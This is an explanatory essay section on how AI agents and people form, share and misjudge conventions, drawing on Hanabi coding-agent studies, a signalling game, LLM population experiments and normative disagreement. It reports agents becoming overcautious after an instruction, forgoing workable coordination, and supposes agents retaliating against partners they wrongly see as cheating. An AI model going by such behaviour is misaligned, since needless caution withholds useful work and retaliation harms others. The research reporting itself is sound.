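### Does it help to write the conventions down?

Many human Hanabi players learn from written conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave the first level of one set of these conventions to coding agents, which are language models that write and test software. The agents then had two hours to write a program that could play with unfamiliar partners. The table shows average scores by partner.

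| Program | Itself | Separately made versions | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows the written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

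Off-Belief Learning starts from the literal meaning of a partner's moves and adds interpretation in fixed steps, so separately trained programs read each other correctly. But they score only 5.2 with a bot that follows human conventions. Agents trained by the same method can therefore share a convention and still misread partners that follow different ones.

The written conventions raised Fable's score from 14.9 to 20.3 when it played with the bot that follows them. That is close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together. The conventions didn't help with the bots trained on human games, perhaps because those bots had learned somewhat different habits. The hybrid, a neural network that learned through self-play while partly imitating a coding agent's program, did best with both kinds of partner.

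Reciting a norm is also easier than applying it. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed four leading models on these conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling them but got only 42% to 75% of the worked examples right.

People can also read too much into a hint. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each played card was to fail if hints conveyed only their literal content. Among pairs of people who played on a website whose community publishes its conventions, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than calculated.

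Fukushima and colleagues also analyzed games between people and three older AI programs. People took similar risks with all three. The cards they played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing, judging only by the literal information in the hints. These plays actually failed 34% of the time with the program that gave hints without reasoning about what the person would do, but only 14% of the time with the more successful of the two that did reason about intent. A plausible explanation is that people looked for hidden meaning in hints that had none, although the measure can't prove that anyone misread a hint.

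### Two codes that both seem natural

Hayler and colleagues designed a game in which the agents have no shared convention. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both earn 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing anything, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability q, using the light earns 10q − 10(1 − q) on average. That is better than the guaranteed 5 from removing the wall only if q is above 75%, and strangers have no good reason to be that confident.

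In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither code was inherently better but settled on "on means cat" as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, considered "on means dog" the natural convention. Other agents used alphabetical order to choose a code, which works only if both partners use the same language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Katze" comes after "Hund" in German.

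Hayler and colleagues then gave both agents a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the agents consistently removed the wall. But in other games the instruction made them too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option when they could have worked out a convention during play. The two models are about a year old, but newer ones don't always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

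The coding agents tested by Chirra and colleagues were much better than older methods at forming conventions during play. In one simulated kitchen where partners must do this, programs written by Fable 5.1 averaged 172 points when paired with separately written versions, while none of the older methods in the main comparison averaged more than 6. Some of the agents' programs signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it, and switch to another. The agents could test and revise their programs before meeting a partner, which probably explains part of the difference.

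Language models may also understand each other more easily because they learned from much of the same text. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found that when two different language models played Hanabi together, they scored between what each scored with copies of itself. Programs trained by self-play often score far below that range with an unfamiliar partner.

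### How groups of agents form conventions

Agents that keep meeting can develop a convention without anyone designing it. In *CoopReflect* (2025), language-model drivers failed to coordinate at first, even though they could message each other. Long messages sometimes confused them. After discussing their failures, they began to use short signals such as "hold" and "go".

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied larger populations in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In each round, two language-model agents independently chose a name from the same list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent knew only what had happened in its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name.

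Some names became the group's convention more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them. Testing one agent alone may therefore not reveal which convention a group will adopt. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name. Once this minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched to its name. The minority size required varied between models.

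A convention can therefore change while an agent is away, and others may then mistake the agent's old habits for deliberate violations. A determined group could also impose a convention that suits it. But the names in this experiment had no meaning beyond the game, and members of a population might resist change more if they cared which convention they followed.

### Punishing in good faith

Agents may agree that they should be fair but disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose agents A and B get nothing unless they agree on a joint plan. Plan X gives A 5 and B 1, while plan Y gives each 2. A's developer taught it that the fair plan is the one with the largest total, which is X. B's developer taught it that a fair plan gives everyone the same amount, so B insists on Y. Like the two booking agents that shared a machine, each may then treat the other's choice as cheating and retaliate.

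Even if both knew that neither was cheating, A would still earn more from X and B from Y, so they have a conflict of interest as well as a misreading.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues (2021) show that learning methods designed to produce cooperation can fail in games with several cooperative outcomes that the agents rank differently. They propose "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one norm and so may find one their partner also accepts. These agents cooperated significantly more.

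But flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. If A accepts either norm, B can get 2 instead of 1 by claiming to recognize only equal pay. A has an even stronger reason to claim that only the total matters. If both refuse to give way, they again earn nothing. Stastny and colleagues conclude that adapting to a partner's norm can't remove this tradeoff entirely.

Norms also need someone to enforce them. Baumann notes that this creates a free-rider problem, since everyone benefits when violators are punished but each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that AI agents still lack counterparts to most of the norms and institutions that help people cooperate. It suggests studying separately whether an agent can recognize a norm, whether it complies, and whether it sanctions others who don't. An agent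 could do all three well and still cause a feud if its partner followed a different norm. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a coordinating arrangement works only as long as the agents accept it, because those who come to see it as illegitimate will resist it or work around it.

### Misjudging what others approve of

People can also be wrong about the norm itself. By custom, Saudi husbands had the final say over whether their wives worked outside the home. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh in groups of about 30 from the same area. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but nearly three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

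A mistaken belief about what others approve of can sustain itself. A man who wrongly thinks his neighbors disapprove of a practice keeps quiet about his own support for it, and they may take his silence for disapproval. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, nobody does anything that would reveal the error.

The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men how many in their group had agreed. All the men could then choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The difference in how many wives had such a job was small and could have been due to chance.

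The correction helped because most of the men privately supported women working. If most had disapproved, publishing the figures could have discouraged the few who approved.
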